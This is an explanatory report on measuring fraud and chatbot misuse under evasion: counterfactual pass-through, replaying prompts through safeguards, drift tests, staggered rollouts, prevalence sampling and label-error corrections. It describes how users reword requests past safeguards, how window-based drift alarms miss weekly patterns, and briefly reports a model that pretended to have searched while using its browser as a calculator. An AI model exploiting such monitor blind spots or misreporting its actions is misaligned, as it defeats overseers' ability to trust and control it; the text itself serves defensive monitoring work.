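Even with chargeback data, a company never learns whether the payments it blocked were fraudulent, because no money moved and nobody could dispute the charges. This is the selective labels problem, which lenders also have with applicants they reject.

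At a PyData conference, a speaker from the payments company Stripe said that if a company trains new models only on the payments it allowed, the training data contain too little fraud and the new model "forgets" how to recognise it. Suppose a model blocks all 500 attempts at one kind of fraud each month. None of them enters the next model's training data, so that model learns that such payments are safe and lets them through. After the chargebacks arrive, the following model learns to block them again. Losses rise and fall even though the fraudsters have not changed anything, unlike in Dalvi and colleagues' game, where the cycle depended on spammers who kept adapting.

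Measuring how well the current model works is just as hard. Every fraud that leads to a chargeback is one the model missed. To calculate recall, the company also needs to know how many of the payments it blocked were fraudulent.

Manapat (2015) described Stripe's remedy in *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*. The company lets through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise have blocked and waits to see what happens to them.

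Suppose the model would block 1,000 payments. The company gives each one a 5% chance of going through, and 50 do. Chargebacks later show that 20 of these were fraudulent. Each payment let through stands for 1 / 0.05 = 20 payments that the model wanted to block, so the estimated number of frauds among the 1,000 is

**20 / 0.05 = 400**

The other 600 were probably legitimate, so only about 40% of the model's blocks were correct. If the model also missed 100 frauds, there were about 500 in total, and its recall was about 80%. Statisticians call this method inverse probability weighting. A company can use the same weights in training, counting each of the 20 frauds as 20 examples, so that the next model still learns to detect the kinds of fraud this one blocks.

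Chance makes the estimate fairly imprecise. If the company lets through 5% and observes 20 frauds, the estimate is 400, with a 95% range of about 230 to 570. If it lets through only 1% and observes four frauds, the estimate is still 400, but the range runs from almost none to nearly 800.

The share let through does not have to be the same for every payment. A company could let through 1% of the payments that looked most dangerous and 10% of the borderline ones, then divide the number of frauds found in each group by that group's share. If it found two frauds in the first group and 20 in the second, its estimate would again be 2 / 0.01 + 20 / 0.10 = 400. But one extra fraud in the first group would raise the estimate by 100. The estimate leaves out any fraud among payments that have no chance of getting through, and no weighting can correct for this.

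The company also has to choose at random which payments to release. If staff released the payments that seemed least suspicious, they would find less fraud among them and underestimate the fraud in the rest. As with randomised blocking, the company should make one draw per card, so that a fraudster who retries doesn't get a new draw each time.

To learn this, the company has to let 20 frauds through, but it also lets 30 honest customers make purchases it would have refused. Facebook did something similar with a small holdout group. Its system recorded its decision for this group but did not act on it, so the company could check, for instance, whether people really rejected the friend requests that its classifier had marked as unwanted.

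### Where fraud went after chip cards

A payment company can measure its own detector accurately and still misjudge the overall trend in fraud if fraudsters move elsewhere. Chip cards produce a new code for every purchase in a shop, so a counterfeit made from a copied magnetic stripe no longer works at a chip terminal. But the chip doesn't prevent someone from using a stolen card number on a website.

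In October 2015, the main US card networks changed their rules so that a shop without chip terminals could become liable for counterfeit fraud. The Federal Reserve's payments study measured fraud before and after the change.

| | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-person fraud, including counterfeit cards | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion | −21% |
| Remote fraud, including online purchases | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion | +34% |
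| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion | +6% |

Remote fraud rose by more than in-person fraud fell, but someone who looked only at fraud in shops would have called the change a clear success. The figures don't show how much of the rise in remote fraud was displacement, because online shopping was also growing and remote fraud would probably have risen anyway. Without chips, in-person fraud might also have stayed at its old level or grown.

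Fraudsters can also stay on the same channel and change the size of their payments. *Adversarial classification* (2018), which shares its main title with Dalvi and colleagues' earlier paper, gives the example of fraudsters who learn that a huge transaction is likely to attract attention and switch to smaller, more frequent ones. If one payment of $1,000 becomes ten of $100, the number of frauds rises tenfold while the loss stays the same. Alerts may also fall if the detector mainly flags large payments. Payment companies can reconcile these figures because they all refer to sums of money. A chatbot company has no common unit for a dangerous request that a user has split into ten innocent-looking ones.

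### Where chatbots differ

The largest difference from spam and payment fraud is that most harmful chatbot answers produce no complaint. Someone who receives spam or loses money has a reason to report it, but someone who asks a chatbot for a harmful answer and gets it does not. If the answer helps with a scam, the victim may go to the bank or the police, usually without knowing that a chatbot was involved. Some victims do know to complain, such as people who discover fake intimate images of themselves, but a company can't use these cases to estimate how many harmful answers it missed in total, the way an email provider can use spam reports.

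Users complain about mistaken refusals, so chatbot companies get the equivalent of "this is not spam" reports but very few "this is spam" reports. Suppose a chatbot mistakenly refuses 1,000 harmless requests and gives 200 harmful answers. If 5% of the people refused complain, the company receives about 50 reports of false alarms and perhaps none of misses. A team that adjusted its safeguards to reduce complaints would keep loosening them, and could repeat the failure in Karne's experiment, where prompts from an over-refusal benchmark made a guard discount indirect wording.

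Random pass-through is not acceptable for the most dangerous requests. A payment company can calculate the cost of 20 stolen purchases, but no company should answer one in twenty requests for help with a biological weapon to measure its classifier's accuracy. Because these requests have no chance of getting through, inverse weighting cannot estimate what would have happened if they had.

A chatbot company has less need than a payment company to let through requests it would normally block. A reviewer can often judge from the text whether a blocked request was harmful, whereas a blocked payment may look the same whether or not the buyer is honest. The company can also check whether the model would have answered by letting it write an answer without sending it. Neither step shows what the person would have done with the answer, or whether they would have reworded the request after a refusal.

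For milder material, such as explicit fiction, a company could let through a random share of the requests it would normally block, then compare what those users did next with what blocked users did. Kireyev's study of chat logs relied on an accidental version of this experiment. Weighting each request by the inverse of its chance of being selected also works for a random sample of the requests that no monitor flagged.

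It is harder for a chatbot company to hide how it responds to misuse. Facebook could let a phisher believe that a blocked message had been delivered, because the message was meant for somebody else. A chatbot's answer goes back to the person who asked, who can see at once whether it helped. The company could secretly give a deliberately useless answer, but it would also deceive everyone whose harmless request the classifier had flagged by mistake. It can more easily hide a monitor that only records, or wait some time after an offence before banning the account.

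Methods that depend on repetition only partly transfer to monitoring AI. Spammers need to reach many people, so they send large numbers of similar messages, and a few reports are enough to identify a whole campaign. Copied jailbreaks are repetitive in a similar way, but someone who words a single request indirectly doesn't produce that repetition and may need only one answer. Stein and colleagues aimed to end attacks by making them unprofitable, which is difficult when an attempt takes a minute of typing and the person isn't trying to make money.

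Chatbot companies also have nothing quite like a spam trap, an email address where nearly every message received is spam, whether or not a filter recognises it. Such addresses let Calais Guerra and colleagues test old filters on new spam and new filters on old spam. A chatbot company can run an old monitor on new traffic, but it has no source of traffic that is almost entirely harmful. If it builds its archive of harmful requests from past flags, the archive will lack the wordings its monitors missed.

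## Separating users' reactions from other causes of change

The refusal rate can change for many reasons besides users' reactions. The company may have released a model that declines less often, or rewritten its policy to allow more medical questions. An advertising campaign may have brought in people who mostly want recipes, or students may have gone home for the summer. If the company has kept its old prompts and a working copy of its old safeguard, it can help explain the change by running new prompts through the old safeguard and old prompts through the new one.

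### Replaying old and new prompts

Suppose a chatbot's refusal rate fell from 8% in March to 5% in June, and the company changed its safeguard in between. The company takes a random sample of prompts from each month, runs every sampled prompt through both the old and new safeguards, and counts the refusals.

| | Old safeguard | New safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompts | 8% | 10% |
| New prompts | 4% | 5% |

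The new safeguard refuses more of the same prompts than the old one, so the fall in the refusal rate must have come from the traffic. The size of each contribution depends on which change we make first. If we change the traffic first, the rate goes from 8% to 4% and then to 5%, so the traffic contributes −4 points and the safeguard +1. If we change the safeguard first, the rate goes from 8% to 10% and then to 5%, so the safeguard contributes +2 points and the traffic −5. Averaging the two orders gives −4.5 points for the traffic and +1.5 for the safeguard, which add up to the observed fall of 3 points.

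*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses the same kind of average, which game theorists call the Shapley value, to divide a change in a model's performance among several causes. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of causes. If a company had changed both its model and its output classifier, there would be three causes, counting the change in traffic, and the company would need to run eight combinations and average over six orders.

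All four cells are worth publishing because the average can hide important differences between them. If the bottom right cell were 3%, the new safeguard would refuse more of the old prompts and fewer of the new ones, but its average contribution would be +0.5 points. In the original example, the cells show that the new prompts halve the refusal rate under either safeguard, and that the new safeguard raises it by a quarter on either set of prompts.

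OpenAI replays conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. To measure how much changes in traffic had affected their forecasts for GPT-5.4, they ran GPT-5.4 on prompts from GPT-5.2's deployment and then on prompts from its own. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the two rates differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. An error of that size is tolerable in a forecast of rare events, but it is larger than the change in the refusal example, where traffic changed the rate by a factor of two.

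The largest errors came from differences between the replay setup and the live product. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had done a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. A company should therefore fill in all four cells by replay, including the two it could copy from its logs. If replaying the old prompts through the old safeguard gives a figure far from the 8% in the log, something is wrong with the setup.

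A company that compares a single week in March with a single week in June could mistake ordinary variation for a trend. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between one deployment and the next, though changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this.

### What a replay leaves out

Replaying old logs through a new safeguard is most reliable for the first message of each conversation, because later messages depend on the replies the user received. Suppose the old safeguard refused a user's request, and the user reworded it twice before getting an answer. The log contains three requests. If the new safeguard had allowed the first, the user would not have sent the other two, but a replay of the whole log counts all three. The old refusal also remains in the conversation and may make the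 new model more likely to decline.

One possible solution is to have an AI model simulate the user. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) does this by having simulated users continue recorded coding sessions with a different coding agent. In a test of whether the simulated users adapted to the change, the replays favoured a more proactive agent 66% of the time, the best result among the simulators compared. To replay refusals this way, a company would need simulated users who give up, leave and reword their requests as often as real users do, but those rates are what the company is trying to find out.

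A replay also can't show why the prompts changed. At least four different stories would make the old safeguard's refusal rate fall from 8% to 4%, starting from 100,000 requests:

| What happened | Requests | Refusals | Extra harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use doubled | 200,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| People gave up on 4,000 harmful requests, and ordinary requests took their place | 100,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
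| People reworded 4,000 harmful requests and got answers | 100,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| People reworded 4,000 harmless requests and got answers | 100,000 | 4,000 | 0 |

The number of refusals is enough to identify the first story, but the other three look identical in the replay table.

Following accounts over time helps a little. Suppose half of the March requests came from accounts that had disappeared by June. If the old safeguard refused 12% of the requests from those accounts and 4% of the rest, departures alone could explain the fall. If it refused 8% in both groups, the people who stayed must have changed what they asked or how they asked it. However, someone who switches to a new account will look like one person leaving and another arriving.

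The label "traffic" can also mislead, because the new safeguard may have changed the traffic. In performative prediction, the distribution map describes this dependence. The same four cells are consistent with two different effects of the safeguard. If all the new prompts were a reaction to the new safeguard, introducing it *lowered* the refusal rate by 3 points, even though it refuses more of any given set of prompts. If the prompts would have changed anyway because of the season, it raised the rate by 1 point, from 4% to 5%.

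Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij define two quantities that include users' reactions in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024). The deployment effect is the average outcome with a system in use minus the average without it. The retraining effect is the average outcome with a new version minus the average with the previous one. They prove that a company can't calculate either effect from data gathered under only one of the conditions being compared, unless it runs a randomised experiment or makes further assumptions.

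They also show how retraining can go wrong when a system succeeds. In their simulated example, about half of all cases end badly until staff start acting on a model's warnings, which cuts the share to about 1 in 33. A model retrained on these better results underestimates the danger and gives too few warnings, so more cases end badly again. Evasion is more complicated than this example, because the warnings change only the outcomes, whereas users who evade a safeguard also change the requests it reads.

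### Choosing what to monitor

Before a company can correct for users' reactions, it needs to decide what it wants to know. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) works through this decision for a model that predicts which hospital patients will need an unplanned readmission within 30 days. Doctors who trust the model tend to arrange early follow-up appointments for the patients it rates as high-risk. If the appointments prevent some readmissions, the model's warnings about those patients look like false alarms.

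Feng and colleagues therefore ask how accurate the predictions would be if every patient received follow-up, or if none did. They consider six procedures, which combine three things a hospital could check with two sources of data: ordinary records, where doctors decide who gets follow-up, and experiments that assign follow-up at random.

| What the hospital checks | Conditions with ordinary records | Conditions with random assignment |
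|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of warnings and all-clears | Every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment; no unrecorded factor affects both treatment and readmission; a preliminary study of doctors' decisions | Every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment |
| The same accuracy within chosen groups | The same three | The same one |
| Whether predicted risks are too extreme for any group | No unrecorded factor affects both treatment and readmission | None |

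The first check is the easiest to explain to a regulator. The third is the strictest and needs the fewest assumptions, but a failed result is harder to interpret, because the problem may affect only a small group or may have existed from the start.

All six procedures use a version of the CUSUM chart, a standard tool in factory quality control. The chart adds up the gaps between expected and observed results from each possible starting date and raises an alarm when the largest total crosses a limit. This lets it detect a small problem that persists.

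Feng and colleagues simulated 12 situations in which patients' risk suddenly rose, and compared the six procedures with a naive one that ignored the effect of the follow-up appointments. The naive procedure raised the alarm fastest when the change affected all patients, partly because the model's apparent accuracy had already dropped when doctors began using it. In other situations it was among the slowest. Every simulation contained a real problem, so the naive procedure's speed doesn't show that its alarms are trustworthy.

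Of the six corrected procedures, those that checked for overly extreme predictions were consistently the most likely to detect the problem. Random assignment gave follow-up to more patients than doctors did, so it sped up detection when the change affected patients who got follow-up and slowed detection when it affected patients who didn't.

A chatbot company could similarly choose among three measures. The number of requests a monitor catches from a fixed collection would show whether the monitor itself has changed. Recall on current traffic would show whether users are getting past it. The company could also estimate how many harmful answers the safeguard prevents, compared with having no safeguard. In the earlier example of two weeks of traffic, recall on current traffic fell, but the number caught from the fixed collection did not.

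The choice is easier for the hospital because it eventually learns which patients came back. A chatbot company can't use random assignment for the most dangerous requests, for the same reason it can't use random pass-through.

### Testing whether traffic reacts

In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) propose a test called CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection for what they call performative drift, which is drift caused by a model's own predictions. For part of the traffic, the test replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern unrelated to the right answers. If each case has a score from 0 to 1, for example, the test might label everything below one half as class A and everything above as class B. It swaps the labels each time a set number of cases has passed.

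Within each interval, the test compares the mix of cases at the start with the mix at the end. If correctly labeled cases consistently become more or less common relative to incorrectly labeled ones, the labels are probably influencing the traffic. A holiday or a news event could also change the mix, but its effects would be unlikely to match the timing of the swaps.

The test has demanding requirements:

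- Somebody must know the true class of every case in the test.
- The company must deliberately misclassify some cases.
- Each interval must be long enough for people to react but short enough that outside changes don't swamp their reaction.
- The test must start before people have finished adapting, because afterwards the traffic no longer moves.

In the experiments, the test was noticeably weaker when it shared the traffic with an ordinary classifier that also influenced that traffic, even when the classifier handled only a quarter of the cases. The test also falsely detected a reaction in up to 20% of runs where none existed.

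The test also needs enough cases of each class. Gower-Winter and colleagues added simulated reactions to three real datasets, and the test worked well on two of them. On the third, card payments of which 0.172% were fraudulent, it never detected a reaction. Harmful requests may be just as rare on a large chatbot. Nobody has yet tried the test on traffic containing real reactions.

A later paper, *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026), uses a simpler design that assigns predictions at random and compares what happens next in the two groups. A chatbot company could do the same by letting through a random share of milder requests, as suggested earlier, and counting how many users in each group send a reworded version within a week.

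If *a* and *b* are the shares of users who reword in the two groups, the estimated minimum number of people in each group, with the usual 5% significance level, is

**N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]**

The company needs about 190 people in each group to tell 50% from 40%, about 6,600 to tell 10% from 9%, and about 72,000 to tell 1% from 0.9%. These are minimums, because at that size the expected result lies right at the threshold for significance and the test would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it four times in five takes roughly twice as many people. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the combinations that a given sample can't separate "regions of indistinguishability". A company whose test finds no effect should report how large a reaction it could have detected.

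### Changes that drift alarms miss

An ordinary drift alarm is much easier to run, because it only checks for change and doesn't interfere with anyone's request. Gower-Winter and colleagues tried two common ones. ADWIN, which they applied to the incoming data, detected all but the weakest reactions to a classifier, but such an alarm can't distinguish a reaction from a seasonal change. DDM, which monitors a model's error rate, missed the reactions every time. In these experiments, reactions could make cases easier to classify, so the errors didn't rise.

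Deliberate evasion can also defeat alarms that work without labels. Sethi and Kantardzic simulated attackers who studied a classifier and sent only disguised inputs they were confident would get past it. The classifier mislabeled these attacks with high confidence, so an alarm that counted low-confidence predictions did not go off, while one that checked predictions against true labels did. Sethi and Kantardzic got nearly as good results with few labels by training a second, hidden model on different features and monitoring disagreements between the two models. This method is less promising for chatbots if both models rely on how explicit a request is, as the monitors in Karne's experiment did.

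Some alarms would miss certain changes even with unlimited data. Most alarms compare two windows of time, such as this week and last week. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) proves exactly which changes such a comparison can never detect. An alarm that compares two neighbouring windows of equal length, sliding forward together, misses every pattern that repeats at intervals of that length, and no others.

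For example, suppose that 0.5% of requests are harmful on weekdays and 2% at weekends. Any seven consecutive days include five weekdays and two weekend days, so with equal daily traffic they always average about 0.93%. An alarm that compares one seven-day window with the next will never fire, although the share of harmful requests quadruples every Saturday. The alarm could miss users' reactions in the same way if a company updated its safeguard every Monday and users spent the first half of each week searching for new wordings.

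An alarm with a fixed reference window, such as one that compares each new week with the first month, still misses a weekly pattern if the pattern's average equals that of the first month. A reference window that keeps growing misses only changes that finish before the comparisons begin. Hinder and colleagues also point out that a company can combine alarms with different windows, so that a change goes undetected only if every alarm misses it.

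An alarm can be more useful if it ignores routine changes. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand follows daily and weekly cycles. Weekends set off alarms with one-day windows, while alarms with one-week windows mainly detected the leak. A chatbot company could also use one-week windows to ignore ordinary weekends, but it would need another alarm to detect anything that users do on a weekly schedule.

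When data is limited, a more common problem is that week-to-week comparisons can miss slow changes. Suppose a refusal rate falls steadily from 8% to 4% over a year, and the company samples 100,000 requests a week. The rate drops by about 0.08 points a week, less than the 0.12 points of random error in a week-to-week comparison. An alarm that fires when the rate changes by 0.4 points between consecutive weeks would probably stay silent all year. If the company compared each week with the first, the same alarm would probably fire within about two months.

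### Comparing accounts during a rollout

A company can give a new safeguard to randomly chosen accounts and leave the others on the old one. The season, the news and any advertising affect both groups alike. If the groups don't influence each other, any difference between them beyond chance comes from the new safeguard and people's reactions to it.

A company can separate users' reactions from other causes of change by combining this comparison with a replay. Suppose the company in the first example had held back a small random group of accounts from the new safeguard. By June, the refusal rate is 7% in the held-back group and 5% among everyone else. The company also replays the held-back group's first messages through the new safeguard, which refuses 8.75% of them.

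| Step | Refusal rate | Change | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, old safeguard | 8% | | |
| June, held-back group, old safeguard | 7% | −1 | Season, news and other outside causes |
| The same June prompts, new safeguard | 8.75% | +1.75 | Stricter safeguard |
| June, everyone else, new safeguard | 5% | −3.75 | Users' reaction to the new safeguard |

The reaction still mixes people who gave up with people who reworded their requests. But the company can now estimate how many people the new safeguard drove away by comparing how many accounts stayed active in each group.

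As with random pass-through, the company should randomly assign each account only once, and holding accounts back from a change is hard to justify for the gravest harms. It is easier to justify when the change is meant to reduce mistaken refusals.

The main weakness of this design is that people in the two groups can talk to each other. Someone facing the new safeguard may find a wording that gets past it and post it on a forum, where people in the held-back group copy it. If the wording also works on the old safeguard, refusals fall in both groups, and the company wrongly attributes part of the users' reaction to an outside cause. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another's outcome.

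Interference can also make a safeguard look more effective in a small trial than it is after full rollout. If only 1% of accounts have the new safeguard, few people are looking for a way around it. Once everyone has it, many more people look, and any workaround they find can spread to all users.

*Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) presents a method for estimating the effect of a full rollout without knowing who influences whom. Companies often introduce features in stages, for example to 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and then 20% of users. The method is to measure the average outcome for the whole population at each stage, fit a polynomial to these averages and extend it to 100%. The polynomial's degree depends on how many people's treatments combine to affect one person. A straight line is enough if the effects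 add up, but a squared term is needed if pairs of people matter jointly.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 harmful answers per 10,000 accounts before a rollout, 94.4 when 10% of accounts have the new safeguard, and 89.6 when 20% do. A straight line through the first two points predicts 44 harmful answers at full rollout. A curve through all three predicts 80, because each extra step helps a little less than the one before. If the curve is right, full rollout would prevent 20 harmful answers per 10,000 accounts instead of the 56 predicted by the line.

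Extending a curve so far greatly magnifies small measurement errors. If the last measurement had been 90.6 instead of 89.6, the curve would predict 125 harmful answers at full rollout, and the safeguard would seem to do more harm than good. If the company measured at 25% and 50% rollout instead, an error of one in the last measurement would change the prediction by 6 rather than 45.

Two of the method's assumptions fit chatbots badly. First, it treats any change between stages as either an effect of the rollout or random noise, so a seasonal rise in misuse would distort the curve. To avoid this, a company would have to finish the stages quickly, perhaps before users had time to react. Second, it assumes a low-degree curve, which Cortez and colleagues note generally can't describe thresholds or saturation. A jailbreak that one person discovers and thousands copy involves both, since almost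 nothing happens until somebody finds it, and after that further searching adds little.

An older approach is to randomise whole groups of people who mostly influence one another. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024) combines this with a staged rollout and finds that well-chosen groups can make the estimate more accurate. A chatbot company could introduce a safeguard one language or one business customer at a time, so that most people who share wordings would have the same safeguard. But the company usually can't see who belongs to the same private chat group, and a text posted in English can be translated in seconds. A few large groups also give the company little to compare. If it gives the safeguard to five languages and withholds it from five others, an exam season in one large country could outweigh the effect it is trying to measure.

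## Estimating harmful use from samples of all traffic

The most direct way to estimate how many harmful answers a chatbot gives in total is to draw exchanges at random from all traffic, including traffic no monitor flagged, and check how many contain a harmful answer. Random selection keeps the sample representative however people word their requests. A randomised rollout can show how users react to a new safeguard, but not the total number of harmful answers.

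The labels also have to come from a method that users aren't reacting to. If a company labelled its sample with the classifier that blocks requests, it would get the flag rate again, because a wording that gets past the classifier in live use also gets past it in the sample. A human reviewer or a separate model can do the labelling instead. Their labels should never lead to a block or a ban, because users could learn from blocks and bans.

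### How large platforms do it

Social media companies have published such estimates for years. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had found over 97% before any user reported it, up from 23.6%. But this figure didn't show how much hate speech the systems had missed, so Facebook treated prevalence as its most important metric.

According to Meta's *Prevalence*, the metric is the estimated share of all content views that were views of violating content. Meta samples views, not posts, so a post that a million people see is far more likely to enter the sample than one that hardly anybody sees. Facebook (2019) compared this to testing air quality, where a station samples the air to estimate the concentration of pollutants. Reviewers label the sampled content, sometimes in pairs with a third person to break ties, and Meta publishes a 95% range. Meta's *Community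 Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives these recent figures:

| Type of content | October–December 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

Meta attributes the fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement, and the rises to real-world events.

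YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, the estimated share of views that go to videos that break its rules, excluding spam. The rate fell from 0.63–0.72% in late 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in late 2024, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

Measured prevalence can change when a company changes its rules or its reviewing, even if what people see stays the same. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* notes that stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised measured prevalence in 2025. The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* quotes Meta attributing several increases in prevalence largely to changes in reviewer training and workflow. To compare two periods fairly, a company has to relabel the older sample under the new rules.

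For a chatbot, the closest equivalent of a view is an answer a user received. OpenAI has measured prevalence this way. For their study of forecasting, Williams and colleagues drew a uniform sample of ChatGPT exchanges and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the final answer in each. The table shows how many answers per 100,000 contained each kind of disallowed content.

| Disallowed content | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
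|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 4.6 |

A refusal adds nothing to these rates, and a reworded request adds to them if it gets a harmful answer that the grader recognises. They are therefore much closer than a refusal rate to what monitoring is meant to track.

### The cost of rarity

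Suppose a company labels 10,000 randomly chosen answers and finds no harmful ones. To find the 95% upper bound on prevalence, we look for the prevalence *p* at which a sample this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

**(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 10,000**

If a large random sample of *n* answers contains no harmful ones, the 95% upper confidence bound on the harmful share is about 3/*n*. For a sample of 10,000, the bound is about 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to 300,000 harmful answers a day on a service that gives a billion.

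*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same rule to a sample of 100,000. A sample that size has a 95% chance of containing at least one case of a behaviour only if the behaviour's true rate is at least about 0.003%. Williams and colleagues mention that their method would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing such a failure, and a 95% chance would require a sample of about 30 million.

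Measuring a trend takes more data than detecting that a harm exists. If a sample contains *k* harmful items, the 95% margin of error is roughly 2/√*k* of the estimate, so 100 harmful items give a margin of about 20%. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, finding 100 harmful items requires labeling a million items. For very rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit on prevalence and warns that this limit may move by a few hundredths of a percentage point even when prevalence hasn't changed.

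Language models have made samples of this size affordable. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that processes over a million items a day. Each label costs about 5% as much as one from human review.

### Sampling risky traffic more heavily

A company can also get more information from each label by sampling more heavily where it expects to find harm. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. Suppose a monitor gives each of a million requests a risk score, and the company divides them into two groups:

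| | Requests | Sampled | Harmful in sample | Estimated harmful | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | 990,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 396 | 50 to 1,430 |
| High score | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 820 to 1,200 |

The estimated total is 1,396 harmful requests. Each one found in the low-score sample stands for 198, and each one found in the high-score sample stands for ten. The low-score group therefore contributes only 28% of the estimate but about 90% of its variance. If reviewers had found three harmful requests in the low-score sample instead of two, the estimate would have risen by 198.

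Moving labels from one group to the other would hardly narrow the range, because the best division of 6,000 labels is about 5,200 and 800, close to the one in the table. To narrow it much, the company needs more labels or a better risk score. Even so, a plain random sample would need about 16,000 labels to be as precise as these 6,000.

The estimate also remains valid when users react to the monitor. Suppose they reword half of the 1,000 harmful requests in the high-score group, and the reworded requests move to the low-score group. A company that counted only high-scoring harmful requests would see its count fall by 50%. The stratified estimate would still average 1,396, but its standard error would grow by about 45% because more of the harmful requests would be in the sparsely sampled group.

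Dobi and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. When they made the risk score worse at separating harmful items from harmless ones, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the 95% range widened by up to 63%.

Pinterest's system gives every item some chance of selection, roughly proportional to its number of views multiplied by its risk score, rather than using two fixed groups. It then weights each sampled item by the inverse of that chance, as Stripe did with the payments it released. In production, this sampling method raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

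Sampling can favour risky items too strongly. In one simulation, Dobi and colleagues favoured them so strongly that a fifth of the sampled items were violations. The 95% range was 2.9 times as wide as with a moderate preference, because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated each estimate.

### Errors in the labels

A labeller, like a monitor, can miss harmful use or mistake harmless use for harmful. Measured prevalence therefore follows the same identity as the flag rate, with the labeller's recall and false positive rate in place of the monitor's.

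Dobi and colleagues consider a true prevalence of 0.1%. A labeller with 90% recall and a false positive rate of only 0.1% would then report about 0.19%, nearly twice the truth. If the company knows both error rates, it can reverse the calculation with a formula called the Rogan–Gladen correction:

**(measured prevalence − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)**

Here this gives (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), which is 0.1%, the correct answer.

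But rewording can undermine the correction by lowering the labeller's recall. Suppose true prevalence doubles to 0.2%, while the new wording halves recall to 45%. Measured prevalence is still 0.19%. If the company corrects this figure using the old recall, it again gets 0.1% and misses the doubling.

To avoid this, the company has to keep remeasuring the labeller's errors on current traffic. Pinterest sends a random subsample of each day's items to human reviewers. Measuring recall this way takes a lot of reviewing when harm is rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, reviewers have to read about 10,000 random items to find ten harmful ones.

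The choice of labelling model also matters. On one of Pinterest's policies, Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points above. A majority vote among three model calls reduced both kinds of error relative to typical single models. But a vote can't correct a mistake that all the models make, and models may well share mistakes if they all treat explicit wording as evidence of harm, as the monitors in Karne's experiment did.

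Another problem arises when a company's model judges its own answers. Sheahan and Carroll warned that their OpenAI judge might be "marking its own homework" when it compared models from several companies. They got almost the same ranking with a different judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model, so the result doesn't rule out a bias that the two share.

Human reviewers don't always agree either. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that mental health clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. An innocent-sounding request can also mislead reviewers of misuse, who rarely know why someone asked. A question about breaking into a network might come from a thief or from a security tester with the owner's permission. Reviewing a sample can therefore show how often answers broke the policy, but not how many people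 meant harm.

### Judging the answer as well as the request

Labellers can avoid some of these mistakes by reading the answer as well as the request. Labelling both also shows whether attempts are succeeding. Suppose a company labels a million exchanges in each of two months:

| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 600 | 400 |
| Harmful answers | 60 | 120 |

Harmful answers doubled even though harmful requests fell by a third, because the share of those requests that succeeded rose from 10% to 30%. If the company labelled only the requests, it would report that harmful use had fallen by a third.

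Even an explicit answer can be hard to judge on its own. OpenAI notes that an ordinary-looking request can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. So the labeller also needs to see the earlier part of the conversation, and sometimes the person's other conversations.

### Estimating what two monitors missed

Biologists estimate the number of animals in a lake or forest by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Capture-recapture, as they call this method, also works with two monitors. Suppose monitor A flags 400 harmful requests and monitor B flags 300, with 200 requests on both lists, and reviewers confirm that all the flags are correct. B caught half of the requests that A caught. If B also caught half of *all* harmful requests, the total is

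**400 × 300 / 200 = 600**

The two monitors found 500 different requests between them, so the estimate implies that they both missed 100.

The calculation assumes that monitor B is as likely to catch a request that monitor A missed as one that A caught. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) states the usual condition that every member of the population must be equally likely to be captured. This condition fails when both monitors miss the same wordings.

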